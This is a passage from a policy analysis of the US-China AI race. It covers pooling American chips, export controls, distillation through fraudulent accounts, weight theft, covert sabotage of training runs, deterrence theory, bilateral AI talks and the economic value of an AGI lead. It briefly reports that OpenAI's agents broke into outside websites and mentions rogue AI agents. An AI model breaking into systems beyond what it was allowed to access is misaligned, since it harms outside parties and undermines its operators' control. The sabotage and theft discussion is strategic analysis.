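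Suppose Huang is completely right that controls would make China's chip industry succeed and that sales would hold it back. The gap in 2030 would then be 5× under both the strict policy, with strong Chinese production, and the transactional policy, with weak production. By selling chips, the United States would give up a wider lead in 2027 and be no further ahead in 2030. His case therefore depends on what happens after 2030, or on what the United States could obtain by threatening to cut China off.

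China's behaviour also counts against his argument. Its government began large chip programmes, such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and it now refuses H200s that Washington is willing to sell. Chinese companies, however, applied to buy more. ByteDance and Alibaba sought 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, which suggests that they would happily stay dependent on American chips if both governments let them. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Washington has also just closed off rented compute, which gives the Chinese government even less reason to let its companies depend on the US.

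Each company would benefit from the policy it recommends. Nvidia wants to sell chips to one of the world's largest markets. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller recalls that Huang claimed there was "no evidence" of smuggling even as reports of it accumulated. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that offer cheaper models. It also rents enormous numbers of chips, which would probably be cheaper if Chinese companies could not bid for them. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are good reasons to rely on outside estimates of the gap.

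### What pooling would change

Merging companies increases the compute available to the country's largest project, but not the national total. Whether this puts the United States further ahead depends on whether China merges its companies too.

The example below uses the best available figures for the largest developers:

- **United States:** At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents and the five frontier developers together had 6.1 million.
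- **China:** The total is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million from April 2026, which flatters China slightly because it is a few months newer.
- **Largest Chinese developer:** Nobody publishes ByteDance's AI compute, so the example assumes that its share equals its share of Chinese data-centre capacity. According to 聯合新聞網, it will have 5.3 of about 24 gigawatts at the end of 2026, or 22 percent. That gives it about 620,000 H100 equivalents.
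- **Chinese pool:** ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have 13.7 gigawatts between them, or 57 percent. On the same assumption, they have about 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

The ratios and months are own arithmetic, again with effective compute growing 12-fold a year and equally good methods in both countries.

| Who pools | Largest US project | Largest Chinese project | Ratio | Gap in time |
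|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.74 million | 0.62 million | 2.8 | 5 months |
| Only the US, five developers | 6.1 million | 0.62 million | 10 | 11 months |
| Both, five developers each | 6.1 million | 1.6 million | 3.8 | 6 months |
| Both, nearly all national compute | 11 million | 2.8 million | 3.9 | 7 months |

If only the United States pools its chips, its lead in compute grows by about six months. If China then does the same, the lead shrinks by almost five months, leaving a net American gain of less than a month and a half. The last two rows are almost identical because once each country has combined most of its chips, only the national totals matter.

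ByteDance's figure is the least certain. Much of its capacity is used to choose videos for people's feeds, so its AI researchers may have far less than 620,000. But the estimate also leaves out most of the capacity it rents abroad. If its largest AI project had only half the estimated capacity, the American lead would be about eight months without pooling and six if both countries pooled. Mutual pooling helps whichever country's chips are spread more thinly among developers, and the available data aren't enough to tell for certain which country that is.

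China might not manage to pool everything either. It can't order a Malaysian data centre to join a national project, and it would have to combine Nvidia chips with several kinds of Chinese ones, which would make a single training run much harder. If machines rented abroad made up a fifth of the Chinese pool and China lost access to them, the American project would have 4.8 times as much compute as the Chinese one, equivalent to a lead of between seven and eight months.

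Measures that change the national totals are harder for China to cancel out by reorganising. If strict enforcement doubled the American advantage, as in Rhodium's scenario for 2027, it would add more than three months to the lead whether or not either country pooled. Building more American chips would help less, since an Apollo-scale budget might buy a quarter more compute, which would add only about one month. China could offset either measure only by making more chips, finding new ways to get foreign ones, or learning enough from American developers to need fewer.

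## How China could respond

If the United States pooled its AI companies' chips and China did nothing, the American lead would grow from about five months to eleven. But China could merge its own companies, copy American models, sabotage the project or negotiate a joint slowdown, and it could do several of these at once.

### A Chinese national project

Pooling the chips of the five largest Chinese companies would cut the American lead back to about six months. Whether Beijing would do this depends on how much it wants to reach AGI first, and there is little evidence that it is racing to do so.

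When the USCC recommended an American project in 2024, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission's report gave no real evidence of such a race. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so when the Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, it could have meant human-level machines or better chatbots.

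Published Chinese policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. The State Council has also ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November 2026 joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. Researchers at a Chinese state academy describe cheap exports as a way to make foreign users dependent. This fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI.

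The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company is aiming for superintelligence. The two House committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would make little sense if it saw them only as exports. Beijing is most likely keeping a frontier industry alive without setting it a deadline for AGI.

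An American project could quickly change China's priorities, so its current ones are a poor guide to how it would respond. Congress would have to debate and fund a programme whose stated purpose was to develop AGI before China, and Chinese officials would then have to explain to their leaders why they weren't doing the same.

China's nearest equivalent to the Manhattan Project is in chipmaking. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state effort coordinated by Huawei had built a prototype in Shenzhen with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the work thought 2030 was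 more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019.

For now China depends on foreign chipmaking tools. The House Select Committee on China found in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and concluded that it still can't make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, strong Chinese chip production would cut the American lead in 2030 from 14 months to 8. The tool programme could therefore matter a great deal if the race lasts into the 2030s, but hardly at all if it ends by 2028.

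### Training on American answers

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They send an American model many questions and keep the good answers as training examples. This saves much of the work of finding out which answers and ways of reasoning succeed. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way.

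The US government says that Chinese developers distill American models on a huge scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* describes a White House memo from April 2026, which alleged that the developers used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. Two House committees opened an inquiry days later, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) shows that distillation was already among their concerns. By November the committees had concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

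There is good evidence that the extraction happens. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the committees relied on federal investigators, who found that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their logs, but their reports agree.

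Nobody has shown publicly how much of China's progress came from distillation. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, but that is a judgement about one company, not a measurement. The Institute for Progress's estimate that copying halves the lead is also uncertain, because Chinese developers' own good ideas would shrink the lead too, and the two effects are hard to separate.

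The House committees also claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their example is a model from Zhipu. According to an American developer, it could build cyberattacks in September about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison is worrying because anyone can download Zhipu's model, but a lag of five months instead of six is only a small reduction in the American lead.

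A national project could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it from the public. If such copying halves the lead, ending it would raise the lead from about five months to ten, slightly less than the eleven months that pooling alone would give (own arithmetic). However, the project would give up the revenue from selling the model, and companies could keep their best models private without merging. Chinese developers would still have legal sources of help. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports the committees' concern that American data-labelling firms sell training data to Chinese developers.

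### Stealing models and hiring researchers

A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the finished model without having to train it. The committees' published finding on extraction concerns models' outputs and training data, not stolen weights, though their report has a classified annex. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software, not model weights, while he worked with Chinese firms.

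China could largely cancel the benefit of pooling chips by stealing model weights. If Chinese spies needed three months to steal each new model, China's best model would lag by about three months however many chips the project had. The United States could still run more copies of the same model. With ten times the compute of a Chinese developer, it could run ten times as many AI researchers or programmers.

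China could also recruit researchers, which is slower than theft but often legal. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google, and both went on to lead AI research at their new companies. Experienced researchers know which approaches have failed, and papers and stolen files rarely include that information. A project's security rules could push more of these researchers towards China. The United States withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.

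### How much theft saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their scientists built a close copy. The Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five to five and a half years without espionage, which shortened it by a fifth to a quarter (own arithmetic).

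The stolen bomb design didn't save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Stolen training methods would have a similar limit, because China would need chips to use them. If theft shortened an 11-month AI lead by the same proportion, it would save China two to three months. Stolen weights could save much more, because they are the trained model itself and a thief can copy them any number of times.

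The Americans also overestimated their own lead. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA thought the most probable date for it was mid-1953. An AI project's leaders could make the same mistake, especially if they didn't know what China had stolen.

### One target or five

Forethought pointed out that a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a more attractive target. Chinese spies can currently target the company with the worst security. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of losing its best model each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses its model is then 67 percent. Merging the companies would reduce the risk of a theft if the project kept its own annual risk below 67 percent.

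But China would gain more by stealing from the project than from one of the companies. If a theft from a company gains China five months and a theft from the project gains it eleven, a 67 percent chance of theft from the companies gives an expected loss of 3.4 months. The project's expected loss is lower only if its risk of theft is below about 31 percent (own arithmetic). China could also concentrate all its spies on the project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that putting everything in one place would make a military attack easier.

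### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country would try to disable a rival's AI project if it expected the rival to use superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly everything) for dominance. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and hold back from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

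"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would invite the attacks it needs to avoid. To make threats of attack less dangerous, the paper recommends that governments spell out the steps of escalation, keep large data centres away from cities, and make AI projects more transparent to one another. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, also founded the think tank that had called, in a memo two months earlier, for a government AI cluster on a military base.

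Sabotage could delay a project, but not easily. The largest American site in mid-2026 held about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, at most 4 percent of what the five largest owners should have by the end of the year. Destroying it would undo less than two weeks of their growth in compute (own arithmetic). Crashing a training run would also cause little delay, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the last one. Secretly corrupting the data or code could cause a much longer delay. If nobody noticed until the end of a 100-day run, the project would lose more than three months. If five companies were training models separately instead, the same attack on one would leave the other four runs intact.

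For deterrence to work, China would have to know when to act. Barnett and Scher worry that deterrence is stable only while countries can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let a foreign government in. A training run spread over many data centres would be harder to detect, because from outside it would look much like the commercial work those buildings do now.

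It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. Automating AI research is an obvious candidate, but Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew gradually between February and August 2026. No single week would have given China a clear reason to attack, and China might not have learned the figures until Anthropic published them in September.

The last problem is that sabotage could escalate. A cyberattack that starts as a warning could shut down a power grid or a hospital's cloud services, and the victim might retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage, the same as under a US national project, though they think sabotage would at least slow AI down. Governments have usually attacked weapons programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The United States considered striking China's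 bomb programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it. That record suggests China would be very reluctant to bomb American data centres but might well try covert sabotage, which it could deny.

### Taiwan's chip plants

China could do more damage to the project by acting against Taiwan than by acting inside the United States. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are within reach of a Chinese blockade or invasion. The company has begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona, but nowhere near enough to replace the Taiwanese plants.

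Closing Taiwan's chip plants would stop most of the growth in American computing power but leave existing chips in place. China would also lose its supply of new Nvidia chips, but Huawei could keep making its own. If one B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 400,000 H100 equivalents, and China already has about 6 million. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year and all of it went to Chinese companies, it would take until 2031 for their total to pass 28 million, the low end of the American estimate for 2026 (own arithmetic, ignoring chips that wear out). An attack on Taiwan would therefore slow the American project far more than it would help China overtake it.

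A halt in the supply of new chips would also strengthen the case for pooling, because a company couldn't soon buy the chips that a merger would give it. If methods still improved threefold a year but compute stopped growing, pooling the five frontier developers would save about 14 months instead of 6 (own arithmetic).

A war over Taiwan would do China enormous harm, so AI alone is unlikely to cause one. But a government that already wanted to take the island might see an American AGI project as a reason to act sooner. Restricting exports would be a less violent response. China dominates the refining of rare earths, which many electronic components need, and American trade negotiators were still pressing it about supplies in November, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

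### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are true, the race is self-defeating. Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have strong reasons to attack it or steal from it. An advantage that large would also require very sudden progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever did control it would have as much power over other Americans as over foreign armies.

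Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, and they accept that gradual progress would let other countries keep up. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who supports a national project because even a modest lead is useful. But that person can't also claim that the country's survival depends on winning, which weakens their case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars and merging the AI companies.

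China's current policy doesn't fit very well with the belief that governments understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States has no reason to race a country that isn't racing. They overlook that American officials might want to finish before Beijing changes its mind. But a project that Congress had debated and funded in public could hardly finish before that happened.

They also think it very unlikely that the United States could hide how close it was to success, because satellites can photograph data centres and analysts can track energy use and supply chains. A project that used existing data centres would be less visible. China would know that the project existed but might have to guess how well it was going, which could lead it to act too early.

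The most important part of Katzke and Futerman's argument is that an arms race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people think of it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, a country gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (Their printed table matches their description only if the payoffs are read column first.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back scores 10p and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

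That low threshold depends on the numbers. The table changes one payoff at a time (own arithmetic).

| Payoffs | Hold back if the chance that the rival does so is above |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 11 percent |
| Same, but being left behind scores −20 instead of 0 | 72 percent |
| Same, but racing alone scores 12 instead of 2 | Never |

The second row is closer to their own assumptions, since they treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a country. Cooperation is possible there but requires much more trust. The third row, a prisoner's dilemma, describes a government that believes it could win safely. So the argument won't persuade officials who think that they can control superintelligence and that China won't attack.

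Trust would also require verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI development. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if training were spread across sites or needed less compute, and both have become more realistic since they wrote in 2024. The companies closest to AGI are also building it as a commercial product, so inspectors could count chips in large data centres but would find it much harder to tell a forbidden training run from one for the next version of a chatbot. Verification is the weakest part of their case for an agreement, though the difficulty of verifying one doesn't make the race any safer.

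### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round of talks was due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, but he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

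Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that rogue AI agents in the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The question is practical because OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites in 2026. The answer depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The governments had not made either detail public before the November summit.

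Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). China's account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, TechRadar).

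Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. None of these agreements limits chips, training runs or research, so none changes the American lead. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

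Talks between the United States and China make it easier for them to negotiate later. Their military officials met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said at a public discussion in Washington that the United States isn't seeking regime change in China. A national project to reach AGI before China would make that assurance harder to believe.

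### Slowing down while ahead

Dario Amodei wants the United States to use its lead to be more careful. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and eventually global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reported. Anthropic also wants export controls to keep China from catching up.

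If China continued at its ordinary pace, a six-month lead would let American companies stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China caught up. If strict controls added three months to the lead, the companies could work at half speed for 18 months, or at three quarters of their normal speed for three years (own arithmetic). They might have more time, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down when there was less to copy.

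The proposal is less attractive to China, which would have to accept a lasting disadvantage in chips and trust the United States not to exploit it. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese officials who take those words seriously would see the controls as preparation for American dominance and have more reason to build their own chips and steal American models.

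American companies can slow down without China's consent, but only while they are ahead. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with Beijing, and Washington might have to offer something in return. Access to chips is the obvious offer, but it would also shorten the lead that makes the slowdown possible. A limited sale that officials could stop if China broke the agreement would carry less risk than lifting export controls, although they couldn't take back chips already delivered.

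## What a lead would do to the economic balance

AGI adds to a country's income only when people and companies use it. A few months' lead in building it would therefore change the economic balance between the United States and China very little, unless AGI made growth extremely fast or the leading country could keep the other from catching up for years.

### From AGI to national income

A country today can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. AGI would remove that limit for intellectual work, because a company could run more copies of the software on more chips. The extra output would pay for more chips, which would run more copies, and some of those copies would do research that raised productivity. Robots could later extend the loop to physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that this stage would start fairly gradually, because people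 would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how fast the loop could run even without new discoveries. They assume that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, and that hardware this fast costs about $15,000. If an AI running on this hardware did as much work as an average American employee, an economy that saved and invested about 20 percent of its income, as Western countries often have, would grow by more than 30 percent a year. They think there is about an even chance of such growth by the end of the century.

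Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automated tasks produce output, part of which is reinvested. Users can run the model with their own assumptions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. They then added three factors that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who can't switch to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

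These results are not forecasts. GATE's default settings produced 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), lists further omissions, such as laws that might reserve the work of lawyers and judges for people. The model also leaves out faster research in fields other than AI, which would raise growth.

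### Why growth could stay slow

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. If machines did some of them infinitely well, output would rise only until the remaining tasks, the "weak links", held it back. Their formula is:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of national income that now pays for the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that intellectual work accounts for a third of GDP and set σ at 0.3. Under these assumptions, perfectly automating all intellectual work would give a one-time increase in GDP of 18 percent.

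GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which would raise the gain in this formula to 87 percent (own arithmetic). The two camps therefore disagree partly about the value of σ, which nobody can measure for an economy that has AGI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The rest of the gap between the models comes mainly from growth in the workforce, because GATE keeps adding AI workers and machines, while the 18 percent figure was calculated with everything else held constant.

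Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation speeds up research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across the private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that the large gains come late, because nearly all the weak links must be removed first. If Jones is right, a country with a short lead would hold it during the months when AGI added least to its economy.

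*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He thinks AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent, because it can't easily learn tasks that have no clear measure of success. AGI could do most of those tasks, so his estimate doesn't apply to it. The paper itself argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having people check AI's work, and that argument might still apply to AGI.

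*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, falls between these views. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, comparing autonomous AI, which can replace workers and researchers, with AI that only assists them. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, with a median of 2.6. In most runs, the two economies took up to 10 or 15 years to start diverging, far longer than any lead that pooling chips could provide.

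### What a lead of months or years is worth

Suppose that both economies grow by 2 percent a year without AGI, that AGI adds x percentage points, and that the leader gets it n years before the follower. By the time the follower has it too, the leader's economy is larger than it would otherwise have been by:

((102 + x) / 102)^n − 1

The table applies this to the United States, with a GDP of $30 trillion (own arithmetic).

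| Added to yearly growth | Lead | Gain in size by the end of the lead | Extra output during the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 months | 0.5% | $40 billion |
| 1 point | 2 years | 2% | $600 billion |
| 5 points | 6 months | 2.4% | $180 billion |
| 5 points | 2 years | 10% | $3 trillion |
| 20 points | 6 months | 9% | $700 billion |
| 20 points | 2 years | 43% | $12.5 trillion |

Pooling would add about six months to the American lead if China didn't respond. Six more months with 5 points of added annual growth would make the American economy 2.4 percent larger relative to China's. By official figures, China's economy has lately been growing two to three points a year faster than the United States', so its ordinary growth would offset that gain in about a year. If China pooled its companies' chips too, the extra lead would be less than a month and a half, and the gain at most 0.6 percent.

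Once both countries have AGI and grow at the same higher rate, the percentage gap stays constant. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would widen, because a six-month lead would represent more growth each year. In an economy that doubled every year, it would represent 41 percent. But if AGI raised output only once, by something like Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent, the gap would disappear when the follower had finished adopting AGI.

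A leader who could keep the follower from getting AGI for ten years would gain far more. By the end of the decade, its economy would be 10 percent larger than it would have been without AGI if AGI added one percentage point to annual growth, 61 percent larger if it added five, and six times as large if it added 20 (own arithmetic). The United States would have to prevent theft and copying for the whole decade and stop China from building AGI on its own chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that this won't happen, because AGI would be a changing collection of systems that competitors can and will replicate.

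The United States could still benefit from having AGI sooner, even if the balance with China hardly changed. If a project brought AGI forward by six months and AGI added five points to growth, the economy would be about $730 billion a year larger for as long as the faster growth lasted. That annual gain roughly equals three years of Apollo-scale spending (own arithmetic). A badly run merger that delayed AGI by six months would make the economy smaller by about the same amount.

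### Whether first invention or wide use matters more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power by spreading a new technology through its whole economy, more than by inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), bases this on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain in the first.** Cotton textiles grew fastest, but Ding says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron, machine-making and mechanisation gradually spread through all its industries.
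- **The United States and Germany in the second.** German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century. American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and the United States became the leading industrial power.
- **Japan and the United States in the third.** Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

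Three transitions are a small sample, and rich countries tend to be good at both inventing and adopting. Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation provides some independent support. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept steadily improving. They used ChatGPT to estimate when businesses automated each task, so the exact figure is doubtful.

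Ding also told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that the path from a new technology to higher productivity is long and uncertain. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, for example, because their owners had to rebuild them and train people to run them.

AGI might not need decades to spread through the economy, because it could do much of the work itself. Copies of it could learn a company's software, rewrite that software and train the staff, and every customer could get an improved version of the AGI on the same day. But a hospital would still have to give the AGI access to its records, and regulators would have to let it prescribe drugs.

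The copies would also need chips. An H100 is about as fast as Erdil and Besiroglu assume the brain to be. If each AI worker needed one H100 equivalent and the chips did nothing else, the five largest American chip owners could run 28 to 43 million AI workers at the end of 2026, and China about 6 million (own arithmetic). The American labour force is 165 million. The assumed speed of the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but that wouldn't change the American advantage of five to seven times.

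Being able to run more copies of an AGI would probably matter for longer than a lead of a few months. In Sytsma's simulations, the number of AI workers each unit of computing power could support best predicted how much faster the economy grew, and investment in computing power was also among the strongest predictors. If one country could run five times as many copies of its AGI as the other, it would keep its advantage even after the other's AGI became as good.

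### Which country is better placed to use AGI

A larger share of people already use AI in the United States than in China. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of the US working-age population used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of China's. China still had about 150 million users, 2.6 times as many as the United States, because its population is larger. For output per worker, the share matters more than the total. But these figures include anyone who uses AI, whereas Ding's argument is about companies that reorganise their work around a technology.

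Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is also better at spreading technology, and Lawfare summarises his view that China is much worse at it than most accounts suggest. He gave both interviews when his book came out in 2024, a year before Beijing set its "AI Plus" targets. Even Anthropic, which considers model quality the most important part of the competition, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

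The United States also invests five to seven times as much in AI as China does, so it can add AI workers faster. China has the advantage in physical production. It makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States makes about a sixth. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half of the world total and nearly nine times the number in the United States.

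China's manufacturing capacity could matter more after AGI than before. Once intellectual work is cheap, physical work limits production, and a country with more factories can use more of what its AI systems design. An American company might design a better battery in a week and then wait a year for a plant to make it. Most industrial robots today repeat fixed movements, and better software alone wouldn't make them general-purpose workers. China's factories for motors, sensors and gears are a greater advantage than its existing robots, because new kinds of robot would need those parts too.

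The two advantages may partly offset each other. China could copy American software faster than the United States could build a comparable manufacturing base, though AGI might help American companies build factories more quickly. If AGI arrived in 2028, the United States would probably gain more at first from office work and software, while China would have a better chance of leading once growth depended on robots.

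### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

A joint report in November by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China found that businesses across the American economy were using open-weight Chinese AI models, although much of this use is hard to track. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

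If Ding is right that wide use of AI matters most, free Chinese models help the American economy in the short run. An American company that runs one instead of paying for an American model lowers its costs, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing from it. But American developers lose sales, which leaves them less money for chips.

The committees are more worried about dependence. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is imperfect, since a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep running that version without help from China. But the committees point out that other products may contain a renamed copy of the model, which makes it harder to find and replace than a radio on a tower. The licences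 of some newer Chinese models also already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Chinese open models have so far attracted users more than investors. Anthropic, which competes with them, says that large companies still use them less than closed American models, and that investors doubt Chinese developers can make money from them. It also says those developers are starting to keep their best models private. But if they continue to release models six months behind the frontier, they will limit how much American companies can earn from a short lead, because customers won't pay much extra for work that can wait six months.

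### What secrecy would cost

If a national project kept its best model from companies, the model wouldn't raise their productivity until the project released it. Suppose the project reaches AGI 11 months before China but holds it back for a year for security reasons, while China releases its own version immediately. Chinese companies would then get AGI a month before American ones.

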